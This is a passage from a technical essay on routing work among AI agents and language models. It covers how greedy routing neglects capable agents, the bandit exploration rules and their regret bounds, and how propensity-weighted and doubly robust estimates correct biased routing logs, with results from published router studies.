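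Text routers therefore probably have both kinds of problem. Greedy routing should learn broad divisions of labour well, such as sending database questions to the Databases agent, because the right agent gets plenty of them from the start. It's more likely to fail where two agents overlap, or where one has a skill that its profile doesn't mention. No experiment in this literature has tested that prediction with written profiles.

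### What RouterWorld measured

The closest large experiment is RouterWorld, which Li and colleagues built from 48,232 single questions and seven downloadable models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each answer was correct and agreed with the majority of six human experts on 92% of a sample of 150. Thirteen routing methods learned under two conditions. In one, they received every model's result on every training question. In the other, they received only one model's result for each question, with the model picked at random.

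Besides accuracy, RouterWorld has a score that rewards speed. It's zero if the chosen model answers wrongly. Otherwise it is

$$\frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell}\times\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

where $\ell$ is the chosen model's response time, $\ell_{\min}$ is the response time of the fastest model that answers correctly, and $r$ is the chosen model's rank by speed among the correct ones. A router that picks the third-fastest correct model, and waits four times as long as necessary, gets 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125.

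With one result per question, accuracy rose by 24.7 percentage points on average, while the latency-aware score fell by more than 0.16.

| Router | Accuracy, all results | Accuracy, one result | Latency-aware score, all results | Latency-aware score, one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model (1.5B) | 54.2% | 84.6% | 0.444 | 0.227 |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.3% | 71.8% | 0.397 | 0.222 |
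| Small neural network | 52.0% | 83.6% | 0.430 | 0.216 |
| BaRP | 76.6% | 88.6% | 0.298 | 0.157 |
| Avenger | 45.9% | 89.1% | 0.371 | 0.149 |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The routers became more accurate with less information. When they had every model's result for each question, most of them learned to pick the fastest model that would be correct, and they sometimes picked a small one that failed. A single result per question didn't show whether a faster model would also have succeeded, so the routers shifted towards the models that were usually right. Avenger, which groups similar questions and ranks the models within each group, ended up sending every question to the largest model.

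This is a kind of neglect, because small models lost work they could have done well. The feedback loop didn't cause it, since the training records came from random choices that no router had influenced. The training method explains much of the shift. In the one-result condition, most of the routers learned only from correct answers, and were trained to pick the model that had given each one. When every model is tried equally often, its share of the correct answers is proportional to its success rate. The largest model was right on 89% of the test questions and the smallest on 33%, so at those rates the largest would have about 2.7 times as many recorded successes. Avenger also switched from ranking models by the latency-aware score to ranking them by accuracy alone, which favored the largest model, because the latency-aware score can't be calculated without every model's result.

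Whether that outcome is bad depends on what the operator wants. A company that cared only about correct answers would be happy with 89%. But a success store isn't neutral even when routing is perfectly random, because anything the gate doesn't record, such as speed or price, has no effect on who gets the work.

The loop operates in RouterWorld's five-round streaming test, where most routers barely improved. The first batch used randomly chosen models, and each router then trained on all the results so far before choosing models for the next batch. The latency-aware scores of the nearest-neighbour router and the small neural network hardly changed. Only BaRP, which keeps trying alternatives as it learns, improved noticeably, from 0.294 to 0.320.

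The flat scores fit Li and colleagues' explanation, which they call confirmation bias, but other explanations fit too. These routers may already have learned most of what they could from the first batch, so more data of any kind would have added little. Or training only on successes may have limited their improvement, as it seems to have done with random records. Researchers could test this by giving a second set of routers the same number of new records each round, but from random choices. If those routers improved and the first set didn't, the loop would be the cause.

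BaRP's gain should also be interpreted cautiously, because its starting score of 0.294 is close to the 0.298 it reached with every model's results and far above the 0.157 it reached with one result per question. It isn't clear why BaRP started so high.

In another test, Li and colleagues had three policies choose the models for the training questions: a small language model, Claude, and Claude with access to similar past cases. They then trained routers on each policy's records. No router beat the latency-aware score of the policy it learned from, and better policies produced better routers, so the routers mostly learned to copy the policies. If an engineer's first routing rule never sends missing mail to Email, a router trained on the resulting successes will probably not do so either.

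The quality of the records affected the router's latency-aware score more than the size of the model that reads the questions. Using a model 13 times as large raised the score by at most about 0.01 with full information and 0.04 with partial information, while starting from records made by a good policy raised it by 0.15 to 0.18.

RouterWorld's longer tasks, in which a model shops online or does household chores in a simulation, show that a lopsided result is not always a fault. In a pool of three models, the largest had the highest accuracy and the best latency-aware score of any single model. It was slower at each step but often needed fewer steps, with a median of 18 on the household tasks against 50 for one smaller model. Several routers gave it all the work, which was better than giving all the work to either of the other two, though a good mix of models would have scored higher.

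With six models, BaRP made a much worse choice. When it was trained on one random result per task, its scores exactly matched those of a router that always picks Ministral-14B, the fastest model. Ministral-14B completed 23% of the tasks, while the largest model completed 60%. BaRP normally explores, but it couldn't here because the records were already fixed.

### Agents that improve after the router gives up on them

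In all the examples so far, a good agent loses work through bad luck or bad records. An agent can also deserve to lose work but later improve. The theorems in this section don't cover this case because they assume that each agent's ability stays the same. The basic obstacle still applies, though. As Banihashem and colleagues note, people stop getting new information about an option when they stop choosing it.

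Suppose Email tries 20 missing-mail messages in February, before it gets its new tool, and solves six. Domains solves 70%, so the router is right to prefer it. With the tool, Email's true rate rises to 90% in March. A greedy router still has 30% on file for Email, so it sends Email no more of these messages and the figure stays the same. This neglect doesn't depend on bad luck, so its probability is close to 100%, compared with 14% in the first example. If 100 such messages arrive each week, the desk fails about 20 customers whom Email would have helped.

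Sending the Email agent an occasional message wouldn't fix this quickly, because its old failures still count toward its average. At its new success rate, it would need about 40 more messages before that average reached the Domains agent's 70%. An agent with a longer bad record would need more.

If the tool had gone to Domains instead, the router would have detected the improvement, because Domains gets the messages. It would also detect a decline in Domains, but too late to help Email. Suppose Domains has solved 700 of 1,000 messages and an update then cuts its success rate to 20%. Its overall average would stay above Email's 30% for another 4,000 messages.

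A written profile can help a neglected agent get work in a way that a table of success rates can't. A developer can add "mail missing after a domain move" to Email's description, and a router that reads it may send the next such message to Email even though Email has no record of success with such problems. This works only if the router gives the developer's words enough weight against a long list of Domains' past successes. An exaggerated description would attract work just as easily. Somebody also has to know that Email has improved. If it improved because its model alias moved to a new version, nobody may know that the description needs changing.

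## Exploration: paying to learn about agents that look worse

A neglected agent can recover only if it sometimes gets work that its record doesn't justify. Bandit theory has three standard rules for handing out such work. To compare them, suppose the support desk now counts attempts as well as successes, and has these records for messages about missing mail:

| Agent | Attempts | Solved | Recorded rate | True rate |
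|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| Email | 4 | 2 | 50% | 90% |
| Billing | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Databases | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Email has been unlucky. An agent that solves 90% of messages has only about a 5% chance of solving two or fewer of its first four. A greedy router doesn't account for luck, so it sends the next message to Domains.

### Three rules for choosing the next agent

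Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy, the router picks an agent at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest recorded rate. If ε is 10%, each of the four agents gets 2.5% of the messages by chance, and Domains also gets the remaining 90%. Email needs about four more attempts to bring its recorded rate up to 70% and become the favourite, which takes about 160 messages.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives each agent a bonus for being little known. The router picks the agent with the highest value of

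$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{m_i}} ,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the agent's recorded success rate, $m_i$ is its number of attempts and $t$ is the number of attempts by all agents, here 124. Email scores 0.50 + 1.10 = 1.60, Domains scores 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92, and Billing and Databases score 0.79 each. No real success rate can exceed 1, so Email's score only means that four attempts prove very little. Email gets the next message. If it really solved only half of its messages, its score would drop below Domains' after about 24 more attempts, and the router would go back to Domains.

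Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each agent at random, then picks the agent with the highest draw. If an agent has $s$ successes and $f$ failures, and every rate seemed equally likely at the start, the probability density of a rate $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{s}(1-x)^{f} .$$

For Domains, 95% of the draws fall between about 61% and 78%. For Email, 95% fall between about 15% and 85%, so Email's draw is higher than Domains' 17% of the time. Billing's draw is higher than Domains' about once in 8,000 messages.

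| Chance of getting the next message | ε-greedy (10%) | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 92.5% | 0% | 83% |
| Email | 2.5% | 100% | 17% |
| Billing | 2.5% | 0% | about 0.01% |
| Databases | 2.5% | 0% | about 0.01% |

A router that reads written profiles could use any of these rules. The system would store counts of attempts and successes for each kind of task alongside each profile, and let the rule override the router's choice. FlyRoute's exploration score serves a similar purpose to the UCB bonus, but its count leaves out failures.

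### What each rule guarantees

Regret, the number of successes lost by not always using the best agent, makes it possible to compare the rules. Over $T$ tasks, the expected regret is

$$R_T=\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[m_i(T)] ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the best agent's true success rate and agent $i$'s, and $m_i(T)$ is the number of tasks agent $i$ receives. At the desk, each message sent to Domains instead of Email costs 0.2 successes on average. Each message sent to Billing or Databases costs 0.8.

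With a fixed ε, the random choices never stop. Even after Email becomes the favourite, choosing at random for 10% of messages loses 4.5 successes in every 100 messages. Four of those losses come from Billing and Databases, which already have poor records at this work. Reducing ε in proportion to $1/t$ can make regret grow only logarithmically, but deciding how fast to reduce it requires some idea of how close the two best agents are in performance.

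UCB needs no such knowledge. The classic version, UCB1, has $2\ln t$ under the square root instead of $\ln t$, and its regret is never more than

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+\Bigl(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Bigr)\sum_i\Delta_i .$$

| Successes lost | 10,000 messages | 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy routing, stuck on Domains | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% random choices, with Email as favourite | 450 | 4,500 |
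| UCB1, guaranteed maximum | 560 | 700 |

The UCB1 figures are worst-case limits, and actual losses are usually much smaller. The guarantee beats a fixed random share only after about 13,000 messages, and a small desk may never handle that many. Engineers often shrink UCB1's bonus because the method is very conservative. With the records above, it would rank Billing (1.08) ahead of Domains (1.01).

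When each result is either a success or a failure, Thompson sampling's regret eventually grows as slowly as possible for any method that works well whatever the true success rates are. At this desk, regret grows as about $2.2\ln T$, or roughly 25 lost successes over 100,000 messages. The formula describes the long run and leaves out some early losses.

All these guarantees assume that success rates stay fixed, that the router learns each result promptly and that the grades are correct. In recommender systems, feedback is noisy and late, and some modelling assumptions are untestable. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore consider it unclear whether exploration's theoretical advantage over greedy choice carries over to industrial systems. An agent router has the same problems.

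### How many trials it takes

Suppose an operator wants to tell an agent that solves 70% of its tasks from one that solves 80%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Each agent then needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.8\times0.2)}{0.1^2}\approx 290$$

trials. If the router spreads 5% of its traffic at random over ten agents, each gets 0.5%, so collecting 290 trials per agent takes about 58,000 tasks. A desk with 1,000 tasks a week would wait more than a year.

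Smaller gaps take many more trials to detect. Telling 70% from 90% takes about 59 trials per agent, while telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250.

The 58,000 tasks are also more than most operators need, because the favourite already has a long record. If its 70% is well established, only the challenger needs testing, and about 150 trials are enough. Concentrating those trials on promising agents saves much more:

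| Use of the 5% | Trials needed per agent | Tasks required |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over ten agents, all rates unknown | 290 | 58,000 |
| Spread over ten agents, favourite's rate known | 150 | 30,000 |
| Two challengers | 150 | 6,000 |
| One challenger | 150 | 3,000 |

A written profile is a poor guide for picking challengers if it omits the skill in question. It is safer to try every agent briefly and drop the hopeless ones. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks has about four chances in a million of solving only one of its first ten, so ten trials are plenty to rule out Billing. UCB and Thompson sampling do this automatically. The figure of 290 assumes a single comparison at the end, so an operator working by hand who checked every day and stopped at the first significant difference would get more false alarms.

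The calculation also treats all tasks as one kind. If the traffic divides evenly into 20 kinds and an agent's skill at each must be estimated separately, the 58,000 tasks become 1.16 million. Routers avoid this by using results on one task to estimate performance on similar tasks. The router in *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes each request with 26 numbers and estimates 26 weights per model, instead of a separate success rate for every kind of request. Initial estimates based on 1,680 representative requests worked as well as estimates based on 8,373. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) also pools its measure of uncertainty across all the models.

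Pooling helps only if the similarities are real. Otherwise, Email's long record with passwords will make the router overconfident about missing mail.

### Duplicate runs that the user never sees

The desk could also run a second agent on the same message and show the customer only the favourite's answer. The customer loses nothing, and the desk learns how both agents handled the same task. FlyRoute uses probes to gather evidence in much the same way during training.

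Duplicate runs can need fewer trials because both agents get the same messages, so neither gets a harder set. Suppose the 70% and 80% agents mostly fail on the same messages, and only 20% of messages are solved by one agent but not the other. About 155 duplicated messages are then enough to detect the difference. If the two agents' failures are unrelated, detecting it takes nearly 300 duplicated messages, which is almost no reduction.

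Taberner-Miller points out that running every model on every request multiplies the computing time by the number of models. Running all ten agents on a random 5% of messages increases the number of runs by only 45%. Each agent would have 290 results after 5,800 messages instead of after 58,000, with 2,610 extra runs in total.

The cost of those runs depends on the task. The most expensive model in Taberner-Miller's tests cost about 1.5 cents per request, so 2,610 runs would cost about $39. Agents that browse the web and write code over many steps cost far more. *EvoRoute* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, cost $359 for the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. At that rate, 2,610 runs would cost about $5,700. Neither total includes the cost of grading the hidden answers.

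Some work can't be run twice. If Domains corrects a customer's mail settings and Email changes them again in the background, the duplicate is no longer hidden. The second agent needs either a copy of the account to work on or permission only to propose changes. Customers also never see the duplicate's answer, so the desk can't use their replies and complaints as evidence and must rely on the judge. In a long conversation, the customer's second message responds to the favourite's first answer, so a duplicate is a fair test of only the opening exchange.

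### How current routers explore

Several routers for language models already use these methods, although most of the published tests don't show how much exploration contributes.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BaRP, the router that kept improving in RouterWorld's streaming test. A small neural network takes a request and two weights, for how much the user cares about quality and about cost, and outputs a probability for each model. BaRP picks a model at random according to those probabilities and receives only that model's score and cost. It is trained with a policy-gradient method, which makes a choice more likely if the result is better than the current batch's average and less likely if it's worse. The training objective also includes a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which stops BaRP from settling on one model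 too early.

BaRP explores only during training. Once deployed, it always picks the most probable model, so a desk that kept retraining it on live results would be using data collected without exploration. On eight benchmarks, BaRP averaged 70.8% at $0.47 per thousand requests, compared with 68.5% at $3.29 for always using the largest model. The feedback was simulated by hiding all but one model's result during training, though the data contained every model's result.

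Wei and colleagues also trained routers with the three standard rules. On the five benchmarks used in training, ε-greedy scored 65.6%, Thompson sampling 64.3% and a UCB method 61.7%, while BaRP scored 74.3%. They attribute the gap to the simple linear models behind the standard rules. But when they gave BaRP a linear final layer, it still scored 74.0%, so something else in the training must explain most of the gap. They did not test BaRP without exploration, which might have shown whether exploration contributed.

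PILOT, which Panda, Magazine and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive LLM Routing Under Budget Constraints*, keeps learning from live feedback. It uses LinUCB, a form of UCB that takes the content of each request into account. If $x$ is the list of numbers describing a request, the router picks the model with the highest

$$\hat\theta_i^\top x+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_i^{-1}x} .$$

The first term is the result the router expects from model $i$, given its estimated weights $\hat\theta_i$. The matrix $A_i$ summarises the requests that model $i$ has already handled, and the square root is large when the new request is unlike them. At the support desk, if Email had handled 100 password problems, its bonus for a domain move would be almost unchanged, provided the numbers describing each request distinguish the two kinds of problem.

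PILOT takes its first estimates from a large set of comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. Panda and colleagues prove that starting from such estimates lowers the upper bound on the regret of a closely related method if the initial weights are at least as close to the true weights as all zeros would be. A separate rule controls spending by excluding models that cost too much for their expected quality, and it becomes stricter as the budget runs down.

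In the proposed deployment, PILOT explores on one part of the traffic and serves the rest greedily, using what it has learned. The budget rule doesn't apply during exploration, so the cost of learning is on top of the budget. According to a summary on DAIR.AI's *Reinforcement Learning* page, PILOT reached about 93% of GPT-4's performance at roughly a quarter of its cost on a mixed set of tasks. Panda and colleagues emphasise comparisons with other bandit methods. Since those methods also explore, beating them doesn't show what PILOT would lose by serving all traffic greedily.

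EvoRoute includes a test of exploration alone. It chooses a model for each step of a long task, where a step might be planning, browsing or reading a file. It looks up similar past steps, discards any model that another matches or beats on success, cost and speed, and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. Zhang and colleagues first filled its empty records by running 50 separate tasks with a random model at each step, which took 3.6 hours and cost $28.80.

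On the 53 easiest GAIA tasks, the full system scored 83.0%. Replacing Thompson sampling with greedy choice reduced this to 76.5%, and leaving out the random warm-up reduced it to 69.8%. Both results favour exploration, but the first difference is only three or four tasks and could easily be chance. The warm-up made a difference of seven tasks, which suggests that a modest amount of random data at the start may help more than a sophisticated exploration rule later.

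Two design choices limit Thompson sampling in EvoRoute. First, the system discards models based on their recorded averages before it samples, so it can drop a slow, expensive model with an unlucky record. Second, it draws a plausible single result for each model, whereas the standard method draws a plausible average. Single results vary no matter how much evidence there is, so EvoRoute's choices always stay partly random.

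### Agents that keep changing

Exploration has to continue as long as the agents keep changing, and old results slow it down. Before Email got its new tool, it succeeded in only six of 20 attempts. Those results would keep its recorded success rate below Domains' for about 40 more attempts.

Taberner-Miller's router handles this with geometric forgetting. Each new request multiplies the weight of all older results by 0.997, so a result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. At that point, Email's 20 old attempts would count as one, and two or three new successes would be enough to put it ahead.

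Forgetting doesn't help a greedy router, because successes and failures fade equally and Email's recorded success rate stays at 30%. It does help when combined with a UCB bonus, which grows as the evidence fades. Taberner-Miller also directly increases the bonus for models that haven't had work for a while, up to about 14 times its normal size.

In a simulation with three models, the quality score of the most used model, Mistral Large, suddenly dropped from about 0.92 to 0.75. Over the next 608 requests, its share of the work fell from 71% to 50%. This was slow, given that the much cheaper Llama model now scored higher on average. After Mistral's quality returned to normal, its share rose only to 54% over another 608 requests, although the router's average score recovered to 97.5% of its original level.

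Faster forgetting would speed up these reactions, but it also discards evidence. With a forgetting factor of 0.997, the router retains at most about 333 requests' worth of results. An agent that gets 0.5% of the traffic would have fewer than two trials' worth, too few to distinguish a 70% agent from an 80% one, however long the router ran. When Taberner-Miller tuned the router for stable conditions only, no forgetting worked best. A factor of 0.997 was best only when the tuning also accounted for performance after a sudden failure.

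The same tuning compared six sizes for the UCB bonus and selected the smallest, so the router explores very little by itself. Each new model therefore gets forced trials, receiving the first 20 requests regardless of its score. The router adopted a good, cheap new model within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, and it rejected a bad one every time. Taberner-Miller didn't run the experiment without forced trials or with the bonus set to zero, so we don't know how much each contributes. All the tests replayed stored results instead of serving live users.

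Forced trials would also suit the support desk, because an engineer usually knows when an agent gets a new tool. Twenty trials can't reliably distinguish agents with similar success rates. About one time in five, an agent with a true rate of 80% would solve 14 or fewer and look no better than Domains. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

The possible loss from such a trial is also small compared with the possible gain. If Email still solved only 30% of missing-mail messages, sending it 20 of them would lose about eight successes. If it now solved 90%, the desk would gain about 200 successes over the next 1,000 messages. The trial is worthwhile if there's more than about a 4% chance that the tool fixed the problem.

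A steady stream of new agents permanently increases the losses from learning. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, study a company that can run only a limited number of models and replace them only at fixed times. Trying a new model may mean dropping a proven one until the next update. Li and Li prove that regret in this setting grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of tasks, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Eight times as many tasks therefore means about four times as much regret, so regret per task falls by about half. Their proof assumes that each model's average quality stays the same after it arrives. If existing agents also keep changing, regret per task may never fall to zero.

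### What live recommenders gained from exploring

The best evidence from real users comes from video recommendations. Su and colleagues at Google ran experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users. One version of the recommender reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and competed like any other video.

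After the help ended, 58.5% more videos collected at least 1,000 further positive reactions within a week than without exploration. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million. Exploration had therefore found videos that became very popular, as well as minor successes.

An ordinary experiment, which usually gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else, would have missed this. If exploration uncovers a good video, the recommender soon shows it to both groups. Only the exploring group is shown the less promising videos, so exploration often appears to have no effect or do harm in such tests. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, for example by letting 5% of users see only their own 5% of the videos.

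A support desk could easily make the same mistake. Suppose half the customers get an exploring router and half get a greedy one, but both routers read the same profiles. The greedy half will then benefit from everything the exploring half discovers. For a fair comparison, each router needs its own profiles and success stores.

The researchers separately tested whether having more good videos makes users happier. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the collection from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further the more videos they hid and the longer the test went on. Su and colleagues infer from this harm that adding videos benefits users.

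They also tested a form of Thompson sampling on 0.3% of the traffic for six weeks. Positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose too. Part of that gain may come from people's liking for new videos, whereas customers at a support desk don't care whether an agent is new. The platform also had billions of videos to search, and video makers in the exploring group responded by producing more successful ones. A desk with four agents has much less to discover, and most of it will be about agents that have recently changed.

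### Who bears the cost, and when trials are too risky

Exploration gives some customers a probably worse answer so that later customers get better ones, and this harm is hard to see in averages. The desk can reduce it by having the judge grade a trial answer before the customer sees it. If Email's answer fails, Domains answers instead, and the customer loses only some time. This protects customers only from the mistakes that the judge catches.

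In some tasks, a single failure can do damage that no later improvement makes up for, such as when an agent deletes the wrong database. The regret formula doesn't reflect this because it counts every failure equally. Some routers limit where they explore. The NeuralUCB router adds its exploration bonus only when a separate part of the network predicts that exploring will help, and otherwise makes a conservative choice. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) requires answers to meet a quality standard with high probability while the router learns what users prefer.

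A limit of this kind protects users, but it also keeps the router from collecting evidence about unproven agents on risky tasks. If one of those agents becomes the safest choice for such tasks, the router will keep passing it over, and entrenchment will continue where errors do the most harm. The desk has to get that evidence another way, by running the agent on a copy of the database or replaying old cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

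## Correcting the records and checking profiles with random traffic

Exploration gives neglected agents some work, but it doesn't make the records fair. An agent that gets one message in ten will still have a small success store compared with an agent that gets the other nine. But if the router chose at random and the system recorded the probability of each choice, an analyst can calculate how much of the difference came from routing and remove that part.

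### Weighting each success by its propensity

Agent A received 900 of 1,000 tasks and agent B received 100, which left 540 and 90 successes in their stores. Suppose the router had given every task to A with probability 90% and to B with probability 10%. Dividing each store by the agent's propensity gives

$$\text{A: } \frac{540}{0.9}=600 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{90}{0.1}=900 .$$

These are estimates of how many of the 1,000 tasks each agent would have solved if it had received them all. They match the true success rates of 60% and 90%.

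Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Ensign and colleagues' rule for discarding police records works on the same principle. In general, let $x_t$ describe task $t$, let $a_t$ be the agent that received it, and let $y_t$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If $p_i(x_t)$ is agent $i$'s propensity for that task, the estimate of its success rate over $T$ tasks is

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac1T\sum_{t:\,a_t=i}\frac{y_t}{p_i(x_t)} .$$

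The estimate is right on average because a task that the agent has a one-in-ten chance of receiving enters the sum one time in ten, with a weight of ten. Since failures add nothing to the sum, a desk that stores only successes could use the formula, provided it saves a propensity with each success and counts all the tasks that arrive.

The method came to recommender systems from survey sampling and medical statistics. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested it on film ratings they had filled in artificially, so they knew the true answer. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly for films that people liked, and used them to grade two sets of predictions. One set predicted five stars for some one-star films, and its true average error was 0.102 stars. The true average error was 0.026 stars for the other set, which predicted five stars for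 some four-star films.

A plain average over the visible ratings estimated the errors of the two sets of predictions at 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. One-star ratings were rarely visible, so mistakes about them were rarely counted. Using propensities to weight the visible ratings gave estimates of 0.102 and 0.026, averaged over 50 samples.

### Why the propensity must depend on the task

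One propensity per agent is not enough when the router gives agents different kinds of work. In the earlier example, 395 of the 1,000 tasks were easy and 605 were hard. B received 95 easy tasks and five hard ones.

| Agent B | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 89 | 1 |
| Propensity | 24.1% | 0.83% |
| Tasks that each success represents | 4.2 | 121 |
| Estimated successes if B had received them all | 370 | 121 |

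B's estimated success rate is now 491 in 1,000, or 49%. The same calculation for A gives 63%, as sorting the records by difficulty did. Using B's average propensity of 10% for every task would reproduce its raw success rate of 90%. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) makes the same point about recommenders, describing the naive comparison as the special case of weighting in which every propensity equals the average.

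### When one record counts for too much

B's single success on a hard task represents 121 tasks. If B had failed that task, its estimated success rate would have been 37%, and if it had solved one more hard task, 61%. An estimate that moves 12 percentage points with one message is of little use, even if it is right on average.

The instability grows quickly as propensities shrink. The next table gives the standard error of the estimate for an agent that solves 90% of its tasks, after 1,000 tasks of one kind.

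| Propensity | Tasks received, on average | Standard error, weighted | Standard error, self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 100 | 9.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 10 | 29.9 points | about 9.5 points |

Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of tasks:

$$\frac{\sum_{t:\,a_t=i} y_t/p_i(x_t)}{\sum_{t:\,a_t=i} 1/p_i(x_t)} .$$

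Suppose an agent with a propensity of 10% happens to receive 120 tasks instead of the expected 100, and solves 108 of them. The basic formula gives an impossible success rate of 108%, while the self-normalised formula gives 90%. The self-normalised formula has a small bias, which was negligible in Schnabel and colleagues' test. Its denominator includes failures, so a desk that stores only successes can't use it.

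Self-normalisation doesn't help much with B's five hard tasks, because five results contain little information however an analyst weights them. Another remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 5%, B's hard success counts as 20 tasks instead of 121. The part of the standard error that comes from hard tasks falls from about 12 percentage points to 2, but the estimated success rate also falls, from 49% to 39%, and more traffic of the same kind won't bring it back up. Schnabel and colleagues derive an error bound showing that overstating a small propensity helps if it reduces the estimate's variability by more than it adds bias. For agents that a router has neglected, the bias is always downward because clipping understates their successes, so a desk that clips heavily will continue to underrate them.

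### Adding a prediction

Doubly robust estimation steadies the weights in a different way. The analyst first builds a model that predicts how each agent would do on each task. If $\hat r_i(x_t)$ is the predicted result for agent $i$ on task $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\hat r_i(x_t)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=i\}}{p_i(x_t)}\bigl(y_t-\hat r_i(x_t)\bigr)\Bigr] .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{a_t=i\}$ is 1 if agent $i$ received the task and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from a prediction for every task, including tasks that went to other agents, then corrects the predictions using the prediction errors on tasks the agent did receive.

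Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 70% chance of success on every task for the agent that solves 90% of its tasks and has a propensity of 10%. Over 1,000 tasks, the model predicts 700 successes. The agent receives about 100 of those tasks and solves 90, which is 20 more than predicted. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 10, so together they add 200 and raise the total to 900. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the basic formula, because the large weights apply only to the prediction errors.

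The method is "doubly" robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the propensities are right. When the system has recorded the true propensities, poor predictions only make the estimate noisier.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a multi-agent version. Several agents draft answers, the router picks one, and only that answer receives a grade. The method estimates how much the team would lose without a given agent. To limit the weights, the router makes a fraction $\epsilon$ of its choices at random among the $K$ agents, so each agent's propensity, or chance of being picked, is at least $\epsilon/K$. With four agents and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the minimum is 2.5%, so no result gets a weight above $1/0.025 = 40$.

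### What the log has to contain

None of these formulas can correct the profile of an agent that a greedy router never chooses, because the log has no results from it to weight. The doubly robust formula would use only its prediction, which nobody could check.

A language model that names the best agent for each task is usually close to greedy, so the desk has to add the randomness itself. It could use ε-greedy, choosing at random 5% of the time. With four agents, the router's preferred agent then has a propensity of 96.25% and each of the others has 1.25%. The system should save the chosen agent's propensity when it makes the choice, because working it out afterwards is much harder.

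A saved propensity also helps when the router reads a customer's whole email thread but the log keeps only the last message. The analyst can't see why the router preferred Domains, but can still compute the weights from the saved probability that it would choose Domains.

The correction has to use the probability that applied at the time. Each rewrite of a profile changes the router's later choices, so Email's propensity might be 50% in January and 10% in June. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) weights each rating by the probability that the recommender, as it stood after its latest retraining, would show that item. Under the paper's assumptions, this removes the bias from the loop, because past ratings affect new recommendations only through the retrained model.

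In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, their method reduced the squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82. The best earlier correction they tested reduced it to 1.90. Their method also improved predictions in two other simulated settings, but a model trained on randomly chosen items still did better in most cases.

Krauth and colleagues' method can also handle items that have no chance of being recommended at some moments, by using results from times when they could be recommended. This assumes that people's responses don't change over time. At the support desk, using Email's results from February, before it got its new tool, would put its estimated success rate at 30% instead of 90%.

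If nobody saved the propensities, analysts have to estimate them from the log. Weighting removes the bias only if those estimates are right, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls estimating them in complicated settings an open problem. Rough estimates may still be better than none. When Schnabel and colleagues made their estimates progressively worse, the weighted results never became less accurate than the plain average. But their estimates came from a small random sample of ratings, and a greedy router would not have produced such a sample.

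Records of tasks with many steps are harder to correct. If a router picks one of four models at random for each of five steps, any particular sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so 1,000 logged runs would contain about one example of it. *The Replay Gap* (2026) adds that changing the model partway through a task changes everything after that point, and that the text a language model writes can vary so much that the log rarely contains what another model would have written. The support desk avoids most of these problems by assigning each conversation to one agent and treating the assignment as a single choice.

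### A test on language-model routers

Tsiourvas and colleagues applied doubly robust estimation to routing. They used two benchmarks that include every model's result on every question, then hid all but one result per question to imitate a log. The larger benchmark, SPROUT, has 44,241 questions and 13 models. A router's score is its accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ represents how much the user cares about price.

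| Method on SPROUT | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=500$ | $\lambda=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on every model's results | 85.99 | 66.97 | 58.83 |
| Predicting accuracy and cost, ignoring selection bias | 66.88 | 54.08 | 38.97 |
| A separate outcome predictor for each model | 83.34 | 63.19 | 54.33 |
| Predicting the doubly robust estimates | 83.54 | 63.58 | 54.56 |
| Nearest neighbours, with outcomes predicted for each model | 84.52 | 63.38 | 56.99 |
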